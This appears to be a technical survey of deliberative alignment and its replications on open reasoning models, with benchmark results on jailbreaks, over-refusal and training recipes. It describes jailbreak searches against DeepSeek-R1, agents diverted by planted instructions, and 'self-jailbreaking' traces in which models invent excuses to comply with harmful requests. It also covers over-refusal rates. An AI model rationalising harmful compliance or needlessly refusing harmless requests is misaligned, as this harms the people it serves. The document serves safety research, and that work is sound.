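# Replications of reasoning-based safety training on open reasoning models

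## OpenAI's deliberative alignment and what a replication needs

Deliberative alignment is a safety training method that teaches a language model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason over them before it answers. OpenAI published the method in December 2024 and used it on o1 and the other models in that series. OpenAI reported that o1 became harder to trick into harmful answers and less prone to refuse harmless requests, two goals that usually conflict. It did not release the rules, the training data or the model weights, so outside researchers have tried to reproduce the result on models that anyone can download, mainly DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models derived from it.

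### Reasoning models and the older safety training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. It generates this text, called the thinking trace or chain of thought, one word fragment at a time, then builds its answer on it in the same way. An ordinary chat model's first few words determine whether it refuses, but in a reasoning model this could be determined anywhere along the trace, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*.

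Chat models before o1 mostly learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers judge a model's answers using written guidelines. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning (RL) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chat model is never given the guidelines. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces the human labels for harm with an AI model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles, but it too uses the principles only to produce training labels.

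OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some familiar failures to this arrangement, including jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse). A model that gets only labels has to infer the rules from examples, and it has to answer without first reasoning through hard cases. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* summarizes the remedy as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". That describes the method's origins fairly, but it omits the step that matters most for a replication, in which the rules become part of the training examples.

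### The five steps

In an invented example, a woman writes that her father has died and asks how to get into his email account so that she can tell his friends about the funeral.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all. Such a model would probably just try to help the woman, by whatever route came up first.

2. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety specification (the written rules on what to answer, refuse or handle with care) into the model's context and collects traces and answers. Suppose the rule forbids help with breaking into other people's accounts but allows help with lawful routes, such as the procedures that email providers offer to bereaved relatives. One trace might cite the rule, weigh the woman's reason and end with the provider's procedure. Another might get as far as "someone else's account" and refuse. A third might ignore the rule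 and suggest guessing the password.

3. A reward model that also has the specification scores these attempts, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. Here the answer about the provider's procedure survives. The flat refusal drops out only because the rule is specific enough to mark it as wrong; under a bare "do not help with hacking" it might have passed.

4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the question, the trace and the answer. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. The trace still cites the rule, but the prompt no longer contains it, so the model has to learn the rule in order to reproduce the trace.

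5. OpenAI applies RL. The model answers safety-relevant prompts without the specification in view, and the same reward model, which still has it, supplies the score.

In the last step, the reward model grades only the answer, not the reasoning trace. Astral Codex Ten explains why with a story about a teacher who graded pupils' reflections on how they had done their homework, which led the pupils to write the reflections the teacher wanted. A model rewarded for its traces might likewise learn to write respectable traces that have little to do with its answers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares the last step to RLHF with an AI model in place of human labellers.

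Steps 4 and 5 do different things, which matters to anyone who can run only one of them. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, OpenAI ran ablations (training runs that leave out one ingredient) and found that fine-tuning on traces gives the model a strong starting point, which RL then refines.

### What OpenAI reported for o1

OpenAI claimed that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals than GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, and called this a Pareto improvement. The announcement shows this in a chart. The system card (safety report) for GPT-4.5 gives figures for both older models for comparison (OpenAI, 2025).

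o1 scored 0.87 and GPT-4o 0.37 on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that combines forbidden requests with known jailbreak techniques. The metric, goodness@0.1, counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt, so it is close to a worst case. o1 complied with 92% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and GPT-4o with 89%.

o1's gain in robustness over GPT-4o is large on StrongREJECT, but its gain on over-refusal is small. The two models tied at 0.97 on jailbreaks collected from human testers. Model size does not seem to explain the StrongREJECT result, since GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model at that point and not a reasoning model, scored 0.34. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in both its reasoning training and its safety training, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

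The results also depend on which attacks the tests contained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, noted that people had essentially designed those jailbreaks against models without this training, and he expected new ones aimed at the chain of thought. Results in the GPT-4.5 card partly support that worry. On a set of attacks that testers developed against o3-mini, a later model in the o-series, o3-mini stayed safe only 26% of the time, compared with 63% for o1 and 50% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reasonably called the low score unsurprising, given where the attacks came from, but it means that a high score on older jailbreaks is little evidence of how a model will handle attacks tailored to it.

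Outsiders could test o1's answers but not much else. The specification consisted of OpenAI's internal policies, and the company also kept the prompts, filtered traces and reward model in-house. Users of o1 saw a summary of its reasoning instead of the raw trace, though the announcement includes one abridged sample trace. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe as having had explicit deliberative alignment training. Researchers can read its traces and study its internals, but they cannot repeat the training because OpenAI did not release the training data.

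### DeepSeek-R1 and the R1-Distill models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with downloadable weights and fully visible traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages of training. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand long traces. It then applied RL on mathematics, code, science and logic, where a program can check most answers. Next, it sampled new solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set. A last RL stage covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

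The RL algorithm, GRPO, compares a model's answers with one another. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer in the group is equally safe, the safety reward has no effect on training for that prompt.

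For the harmlessness part of the last stage, DeepSeek used a separate safety reward model. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that it was trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the RL itself used 12,000 harmlessness questions. This is much closer to RLHF than to deliberative alignment, since DeepSeek doesn't describe R1 learning a specification. DeepSeek does have written safety standards with eleven clauses, but the supplement presents them as the prompt for a filter around its online service, which people who download the weights don't get.

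DeepSeek's recipe also differs from OpenAI's in that its harmlessness reward covers the whole response, including the trace. OpenAI avoided putting this pressure on the trace in RL. The safety RL also lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of factual questions, mainly because R1 refused some of them. It scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of the older DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* says the model could have passed 70% without the safety RL.

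Most replications use R1's smaller relatives, the R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made these six models by distillation, which means training existing models (the students) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The students are Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the same 800,000 examples by SFT alone, with no RL. The supplement sorts those examples into mathematics, code, science, logic and a general category. None of these categories is for safety, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no safety-specific training documented for the distilled models. DeepSeek also describes collecting the examples before R1's harmlessness stage, so the students would have copied a teacher that had not yet been through that stage.

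This makes the R1-Distill models a fair stand-in for the helpful-only model of step 1, and the smaller ones fit on a university's hardware. The match is imperfect because the 70-billion-parameter model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as a chat assistant, and the general examples partly reuse DeepSeek-V3's training data, which may well contain refusals. Researchers who built on these models in early 2025 also knew less about them. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details on training data and safety in response to peer review, and the *Nature* version came out only that September.

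### A checklist for replications

Few academic groups can carry out all five steps at OpenAI's scale, so it helps to ask of each paper which steps it kept.

| Step | Full replication | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting model | A reasoning model without safety training | A model that already refuses many harmful requests |
| 2. Traces | The model writes its own, with specific written rules in context | A stronger model writes them, or nobody supplies rules |
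| 3. Filter | A judge with the same rules selects the examples | A general safe/unsafe classifier selects them, or nothing does |
| 4. Fine-tuning | Examples keep the trace and drop the rules | Examples contain answers only, or the rules stay in the prompt |
| 5. RL | A judge with the rules scores new answers | Training stops after step 4 |

The shortcut in step 2, training on another model's reasoning, makes a safety gain harder to explain. OpenAI's model wrote its own training traces, so its gain can't have come from imitating a stronger model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists several academic versions that use a different model's reasoning, and does so itself. It also finds that larger teachers give fewer harmful responses on the training prompts. A student that improves under such a teacher may have learned to reason over rules, or it may have picked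 up a safer model's refusals, and safety scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Skipping step 5 is the easiest way to reduce the work, and the replication may still succeed if OpenAI's ablations carry over. However, *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety datasets distilled from DeepSeek-based models transfer poorly to a model with a different architecture, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, and that too much SFT can damage reasoning ability. The paper proposes RL, and these findings support its case, but they are still relevant to the early recipes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of these recipes, SafeChain and STAR-1, as following a strategy similar to OpenAI's, and both are fine-tuning datasets.

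### Reading the scores

Papers in this literature often report two rates, and lower is better for both. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Neither means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

DeepSeek's own 1,120-question safety test gives a less extreme case. In the *Nature* supplement, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet give unsafe answers at similar rates, 9.0% and 10.7%, but o1 refuses 50.4% of the questions and Claude refuses 3.6%. R1 without its filter gives more unsafe answers and refuses few questions. The questions are sensitive rather than harmless, so the refusals are not strictly over-refusals, and some of o1's may come from filters around the model. Still, anyone who saw only the unsafe-answer rates would misjudge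 how o1 and Claude behave.

Most papers use another model to judge whether responses are unsafe. This is either a general chat model or a guard model, which is a classifier such as Llama-Guard that labels responses safe or unsafe. The choice of model can change the results. DeepSeek first used a smaller judge model for one benchmark, found it unreliable, and switched to GPT-4o.

A replication also needs to use the benchmarks carefully. StrongREJECT scores depend on the measure. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports 0.97 for o3, but that is the share of all outputs that were safe, so it shouldn't be compared with o1's 0.87, which was measured on the hardest tenth of jailbreak techniques. WildJailbreak, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains synthetic jailbreaks modelled on tactics real users have tried, plus harmless prompts that resemble them, so a paper has to state which part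 it used.

XSTest causes the most confusion. It contains both harmless and harmful prompts, and some papers use it to measure over-refusal while others use it to measure correct refusal. A 90% refusal rate is very poor on the harmless prompts but good on the harmful ones. Other papers combine both sets into a single score, which can change how models rank. In OpenAI's results on the harmless prompts, o1 scores higher than GPT-4o, 92% to 89%. In the combined scores that DeepSeek took from Stanford's HELM evaluation platform, GPT-4o scores higher, 97.3 to 97.0, though this is a different version of GPT-4o.

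## Safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 and other open reasoning models, 2025 to 2026

o1 had both long reasoning and training on written safety rules, so its scores can't show what the reasoning would do alone. The open reasoning models of early 2025 come closer to that case, since many of them learned to reason at length with little or no safety training on top. If long reasoning by itself made a model more careful, they should have been hard to misuse. Most of them were not. It is less clear that the reasoning is to blame, because many of these models also lacked the safety training that ordinary chat models get.

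### SafeChain's test of twelve models

In February 2025, Jiang, Xu and colleagues ran an early broad test in *SAFECHAIN*, the paper that introduced the SafeChain training set. They gave twelve reasoning models 310 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The StrongREJECT requests were plain, without the jailbreak techniques that OpenAI used on o1, so the StrongREJECT scores can't be compared with o1's 0.87. Jiang and colleagues labelled the responses with Llama-Guard, which they chose after checking four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses. Llama-Guard agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, and a simple search for refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time.

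The table gives the percentage of safe responses, with one response per prompt. R1-7B, for example, is the R1-Distill model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Starting model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 |
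| R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| R1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 97.1 | 64.0 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Flash | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-o1 (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.1 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not given | 89.5 | 53.2 |
| Kimi k1.5 | not given | 76.4 | 46.4 |

R1 did fairly well on plain requests and much worse on jailbreaks. The distilled models did badly on both. Oddly, all six had higher safety scores on jailbreaks than on plain requests. Perhaps a weaker model fails to follow a long, convoluted prompt and writes something harmless, which a guard model would label safe.

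Sampling only one response per prompt also makes the models look safer than they are. When Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests, 60.0% of R1-70B's responses were safe, but all five responses were safe for only 33.3% of the requests.

For R1 and the distilled models, Llama-Guard also labelled the thinking trace and the answer separately. On StrongREJECT, both were safe in 41.1% of responses and both were unsafe in 34.8%. Another 22.4% had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and 1.7% had a safe trace and an unsafe answer. About 61% of unsafe traces were therefore followed by an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of safe traces. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 82% and 12%.

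### Changing the length of the trace

An unsafe trace might cause an unsafe answer, or both might come from a prompt that the model would have complied with anyway. Jiang and colleagues partly separated these two explanations by changing how long the six distilled models think, without retraining them. They did not do this with R1 itself.

- **ZeroThink** fills in an empty trace, so the model has to answer at once.
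- **LessThink** fills in one short canned trace, which includes the words "I can answer it without thinking much".
- **MoreThink** stops the model from ending its trace. The software replaces the end marker, sometimes with the word "Wait", until it has done so ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

| Safe responses (%) | ZeroThink | LessThink | Default | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
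| R1-7B, StrongREJECT | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 89.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| R1-70B, StrongREJECT | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

With an empty reasoning trace, R1-7B responded unsafely to one of 310 forbidden requests. The experiment doesn't establish that thinking makes these models unsafe.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is the main gap in their study. A model that answers immediately might also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process and still score just as well on their tests.

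The scoring also favours ZeroThink, because the safety metrics cover the trace and the answer together, so removing the trace removes text that Llama-Guard could have flagged. This can't explain the whole effect, because 36.5% of the answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe on their own, and ZeroThink eliminated nearly all of those.

Safety also does not consistently rise or fall with the length of reasoning. The default length was the least safe of the four settings. MoreThink, which lengthens the reasoning, scored better than the default for all six models on both benchmarks, and by 31.6 percentage points for R1-70B on StrongREJECT. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model more chance to revisit and correct an unsafe line of thought.

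It is unclear where the ZeroThink refusals come from. The paper attributes them to the models' "instinct", but R1-1.5B scored 95.2% on StrongREJECT with an empty trace, and its base was a mathematics model that had not been tuned as a chat assistant. One possible source is refusals among the general examples in DeepSeek's distillation data.

### Why Cisco measured 100%

Shortly after R1's release, Cisco reported an attack success rate of 100% against it. Cisco's test measured something different from the SafeChain tests, in which R1 responded safely to most prompts of both kinds. Jiang and colleagues sent fixed prompts and counted how many drew unsafe responses. Cisco took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, and ran an algorithm that searches for a jailbreak for each one. It counted a request as a success if the search found a jailbreak that worked.

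A modest failure rate per prompt turns into near-certain failure under a search. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

In SafeChain's tests, R1 failed on 37.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are harder to get through than others, but a search can also use failed attempts to improve later ones. The SafeChain and Cisco figures can therefore both be right, because the first estimates how often a given prompt works and the second estimates whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

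Cisco, which sells AI security products, suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, including chain-of-thought and distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. Its test did not isolate the effects of those methods. Cisco also reported that o1, another reasoning model, blocked most of the attacks.

The US government later got a similar number with a single known technique. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, summarizes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The announcement has a strong political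 slant and doesn't specify which of the four US models the 8% covers. But those four include GPT-5 and gpt-oss, which also reason before they answer, so long reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, yet attacks on it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

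### Missing or overwritten safety training

DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models are fairly easy to misuse. Showing that reasoning makes them less safe would require comparison models with the same safety training but no long reasoning, and few such models exist.

QwQ and Sky-T1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and both write long reasoning traces, but QwQ responded safely to 97.1% of the StrongREJECT requests and Sky-T1 to 51.4%. Because both models reason at length, this gap shows how much other parts of their training can affect safety.

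Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared two DeepSeek models with non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 gave a higher share of safe responses than DeepSeek-V3 on AIR-Bench, which covers government and company policies (51.6% vs. 38.8%), but a lower share on requests for help with cyberattacks (7.4% vs. 14.6%) and in tests of whether a model will run harmful code (49.6% vs. 82.2%). These differences can't be attributed to reasoning training alone, because DeepSeek started from the same base model but then gave R1 and V3 different safety training as well.

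R1-70B is a better case for judging how distillation affects safety because its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, already had safety training. R1-70B was less safe than Llama on all four of the harmful-request benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used. For example, it scored 46.0% on AIR-Bench and 43.2% on the code test, while Llama scored 52.9% and 70.4%. It was also no more helpful on harmless prompts, fully answering 94.8% of those in XSTest, compared with 96.8% for Llama. However, jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1-70B (74.6%) than against Llama (82.1%), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that distillation reduced safety in every test.

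Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from the same two models, and it judged Llama's response safer in 45.7% of pairs. The paper also gives a figure of 32.3% for R1-70B. A caption describes this as the share of R1-70B's responses that were safe, but because the test was pairwise, it seems more likely to be the share of pairs in which R1-70B's response was judged safer.

Fine-tuning on R1's outputs probably weakened Llama's safety training, but that doesn't show that the reasoning was the cause. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training even in models that don't reason.

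The other five distilled models can't have lost chat safety training in this way, because they started from models that had not been through instruction tuning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them (R1-1.5B, R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B) with instruction-tuned counterparts. On HADES, a set of harmful prompts, the average safety score was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones. DeepSeek made R1-14B from Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, while the comparison model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The distilled models never had the safety training that their counterparts had, so the gap reflects that missing training at least as much as any effect of reasoning.

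The other results in that paper are mixed. Under prompts that encouraged the models to reveal personal data, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time and the instruction-tuned ones 96.5%. Kini and colleagues also tested the s1.1 models, which other researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on reasoning examples, so these can be compared directly with the models they started from. Their average toxicity score on neutral prompts was 41.9%, compared with 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models. They also appeared to refuse 82.7% of simple, harmless moral questions. Some of these apparent refusals probably reflect trouble with the answer format rather than caution, because the smallest s1.1 model refused all of the questions when given no examples and almost none when given five worked examples.

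### Self-jailbreaking

The s1.1 models also provide the best evidence that the content of a trace can do harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes reasoning models that identify a request as harmful and then produce a reason to comply. One s1.1 model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. Its trace described this as a serious crime, then raised the possibility that the user was a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. The model then wrote the plan. Other traces treat the request as fiction or include speculation that it is legal in another country.

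Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on StrongREJECT. With no jailbreak in the prompt, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% after reasoning training. Between 20% and 60% of the successes involved self-jailbreaking. The absolute rates are probably somewhat inflated, because any harmfulness score above 1 on a scale of 1 to 5 counted as a success. The test also fixed the thinking length at 500 tokens, which leaves the models little room to reconsider.

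When asked directly, the three models that Yong and Bach checked still correctly classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. The s1.1 model did not learn the excuses from its training data, which consists of 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems. A search of that data for phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" found none.

To see what had changed, the researchers used contrasting system prompts to find two directions in s1.1-7B's internal activations, one associated with compliance and one with judging a request harmful. They then measured how far the activations pointed along each direction.

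The fine-tuned model's compliance was already much higher than the original Qwen model's at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any of its trace. That part of the increase comes from the fine-tuning, not the reasoning on a given request, but the trace raises compliance further. Yong and Bach took 102 self-jailbreaking examples and regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone, keeping everything before it the same. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less.

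They could also reverse the effect. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, they changed the activations $h_l$ at each layer $l$ to

$$h_l + \alpha_l v_l,$$

where $v_l$ is the perceived-harm direction and $\alpha_l$ sets the strength. As the strength increased, the model refused more often.

Yong and Bach propose that ZeroThink works by preventing self-jailbreaking, since a model with an empty reasoning trace can't use the trace to justify complying. This can explain only part of the effect, because ZeroThink removed nearly all of the unsafe cases, and self-jailbreaking appeared in at most about 60% of them.

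A small amount of safety training fixed most of the problem in s1.1-7B. Adding 50 examples from STAR-1, a safety dataset with reasoning traces, to the 1,000 in the model's training mix raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 95% without reducing its accuracy on mathematics and science, so long reasoning and refusal are evidently compatible. About 37% of the resulting model's safe responses still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace, where the model wrote an excuse for complying but then refused.

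### gpt-oss in Huawei's ranking

Some reasoning models that received plenty of safety training do well on safety tests, as expected if missing safety training is the main problem. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, tested 32 open models from 13 families on five benchmarks. Each model's score was the average of its worst results on the five benchmarks across several attack settings. The three safest models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. All three are reasoning models, and the two from OpenAI had deliberative alignment training. The R1-Distill family was among the three most vulnerable.

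The ranking does not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning gives models a significant safety advantage. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek used different data and methods and put different amounts of effort into safety, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these "are not directly comparable". Gemma-3-27B-IT, which isn't a reasoning model, also ranked in the top five, while Seed-OSS, which can reason, was in one of the three most vulnerable families.

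Some models in the study can answer with or without thinking, which allows a comparison on the same weights. On SorryBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, four of these models gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time with thinking and 9.3% without. A response counted as unsafe if either its reasoning trace or its answer was unsafe. The rate with thinking falls to 10.8% when only answers are counted, which removes most of the gap. The effect also varied by model. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7.0% to 13.3% for Qwen3-32B and lowered it from 14.9% to 9.1% for GLM-4.5-Air.

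Under the strongest attack in the study, gpt-oss-120b complied with none of the requests in AdvBench, another benchmark, when it could reason first, and with 35.2% when the researchers made it skip the reasoning. This suggests that the model uses its reasoning trace to refuse, as deliberative alignment intends. But the result doesn't show that the written safety rules cause the refusals. Testing that would require a second gpt-oss model trained the same way but without the safety specification, and no such model is public.

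## The first training recipes, 2025: SafeChain, STAIR, STAR-1 and TARS

In 2025, four groups of researchers tried adding safety training to open reasoning models, which should help if the models were unsafe mainly because they lacked it. Jiang and colleagues built the SafeChain training set. For *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tree search to find good reasoning steps to train on. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote safety rules and used them to make 1,000 training examples. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used RL in a recipe they call TARS.

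None of these recipes includes all five steps of deliberative alignment. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce OpenAI's method directly in a smaller experiment, which has its own row below.

| Recipe | Models trained | Source of the traces | Specific rules in context | Filter | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | R1-7B, R1-8B | R1-70B | No | Llama-Guard | No |
| STAIR | Two chat models | GPT-4o, then the model itself | No | Drops unsafe or badly formatted answers | Preference training on the model's own ratings |
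| STAIR's reproduction | R1-8B, OpenO1-8B | Apparently the model itself | Yes | Keeps refusals | No |
| STAR-1 | Five R1-Distill models | R1 | Yes | GPT-4o scores against the rules | No |
| TARS | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1 | No | Drops empty traces | Yes, with no rules |

### SafeChain and the cost of direct answers

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and had R1-70B generate five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard labelled all five responses safe, then picked one response at random. This left 40,000 examples.

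The filter removed any harmful prompt that got an unsafe response from R1-70B even once in five tries, and R1-70B is far from safe itself. As a side effect, the training set probably contains few of the prompts on which R1-70B fails, where training would help most.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts paired with direct answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on the first two benchmarks and the percentage of correct solutions on the other two, which test mathematics and coding.

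| Model and training data | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, untrained | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| R1-8B, untrained | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |

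Training on SafeChain preserved coding ability, but R1-7B still responded unsafely to nearly half of the plain forbidden requests. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers made both models much safer but much worse at coding. Jiang and colleagues credit the safety gain to GPT-3.5's strict moderation, but the GPT-3.5 answers also lack reasoning traces, which could explain the gain. A model that has learned to answer without thinking would lose coding ability and give Llama-Guard less text to flag, as with ZeroThink.

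Llama-Guard both filtered the SafeChain data and judged the results, so the models were trained on the kind of responses that Llama-Guard rates as safe. This should favour SafeChain in the evaluation, so its modest gain looks even weaker.

SafeChain has one clear advantage in avoiding refusals of harmless prompts, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure. Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SAVeR²*, 2026) found that R1-7B trained on SafeChain refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

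### STAIR's three stages

For STAIR, Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, instruction-tuned chat models that already refuse many harmful requests. STAIR therefore adds reasoning to models that have had some safety training. SafeChain instead starts with models that can already reason and trains them to be safer.

1. **Structured reasoning.** GPT-4o writes step-by-step responses to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half of them harmful. Its instructions ask it to look for risks but give no specific rules. The chat model learns the format by SFT.
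2. **Tree search and preference training.** The model writes several possible next steps from the same point and continues each to a final answer. It rates its own answers for safety and helpfulness, and the search passes the ratings back to the steps that led there. Pairs of alternative steps with different ratings then serve as data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. Zhang and colleagues ran this stage three times.
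3. **Search at test time.** The same trees supply data for a second model that scores partial responses. It selects among several candidates when the finished model answers a user.

The reward in the second stage combines safety $S$ and helpfulness $H$, both between −1 and 1, with $S$ positive for safe answers:

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S(H + 2).$$

Suppose someone asks how to break into a stranger's email account. A detailed answer might get $H = 0.9$ and $S = -0.9$, so $R = -0.81 - 1.8 = -2.61$. A refusal with $H = -0.5$ and $S = 0.9$ gets $R = -0.45 + 1.8 = 1.35$. Because $H + 2$ is always positive, a safe answer always gets a higher reward than an unsafe one. Helpfulness lowers the reward for an unsafe answer, so a vague one with $H = -0.5$ and the same $S$ would get $-1.35$ instead of $-2.61$.

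On a harmless question where every answer has $S = 1$, the reward is $H + 2$, so the most helpful answer gets the highest reward. On a borderline question, a useful answer that the model rates as only fairly safe ($S = 0.3$, $H = 0.9$) gets 0.87, while a refusal with $S = 1$ and $H = -0.5$ gets 1.5. The formula therefore favours refusing when the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues used the harmful prompts in XSTest, so their scores don't measure how often this happens.

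STAIR compares its method with SFT, DPO and SACPO, a two-step version of DPO designed to balance safety and helpfulness. These are the results for Llama. The StrongREJECT column shows a goodness score from 0 to 1 under two jailbreak methods, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's.

| Training | StrongREJECT, jailbroken | XSTest, harmful prompts refused | AlpacaEval wins | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
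|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 88.0% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 94.5% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| DPO | 0.51 | 86.0% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 88.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR, stage 1 | 0.65 | 85.5% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, stages 1 and 2 | 0.88 | 99.0% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

Searching at test time raised the StrongREJECT score further, to 0.94, about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

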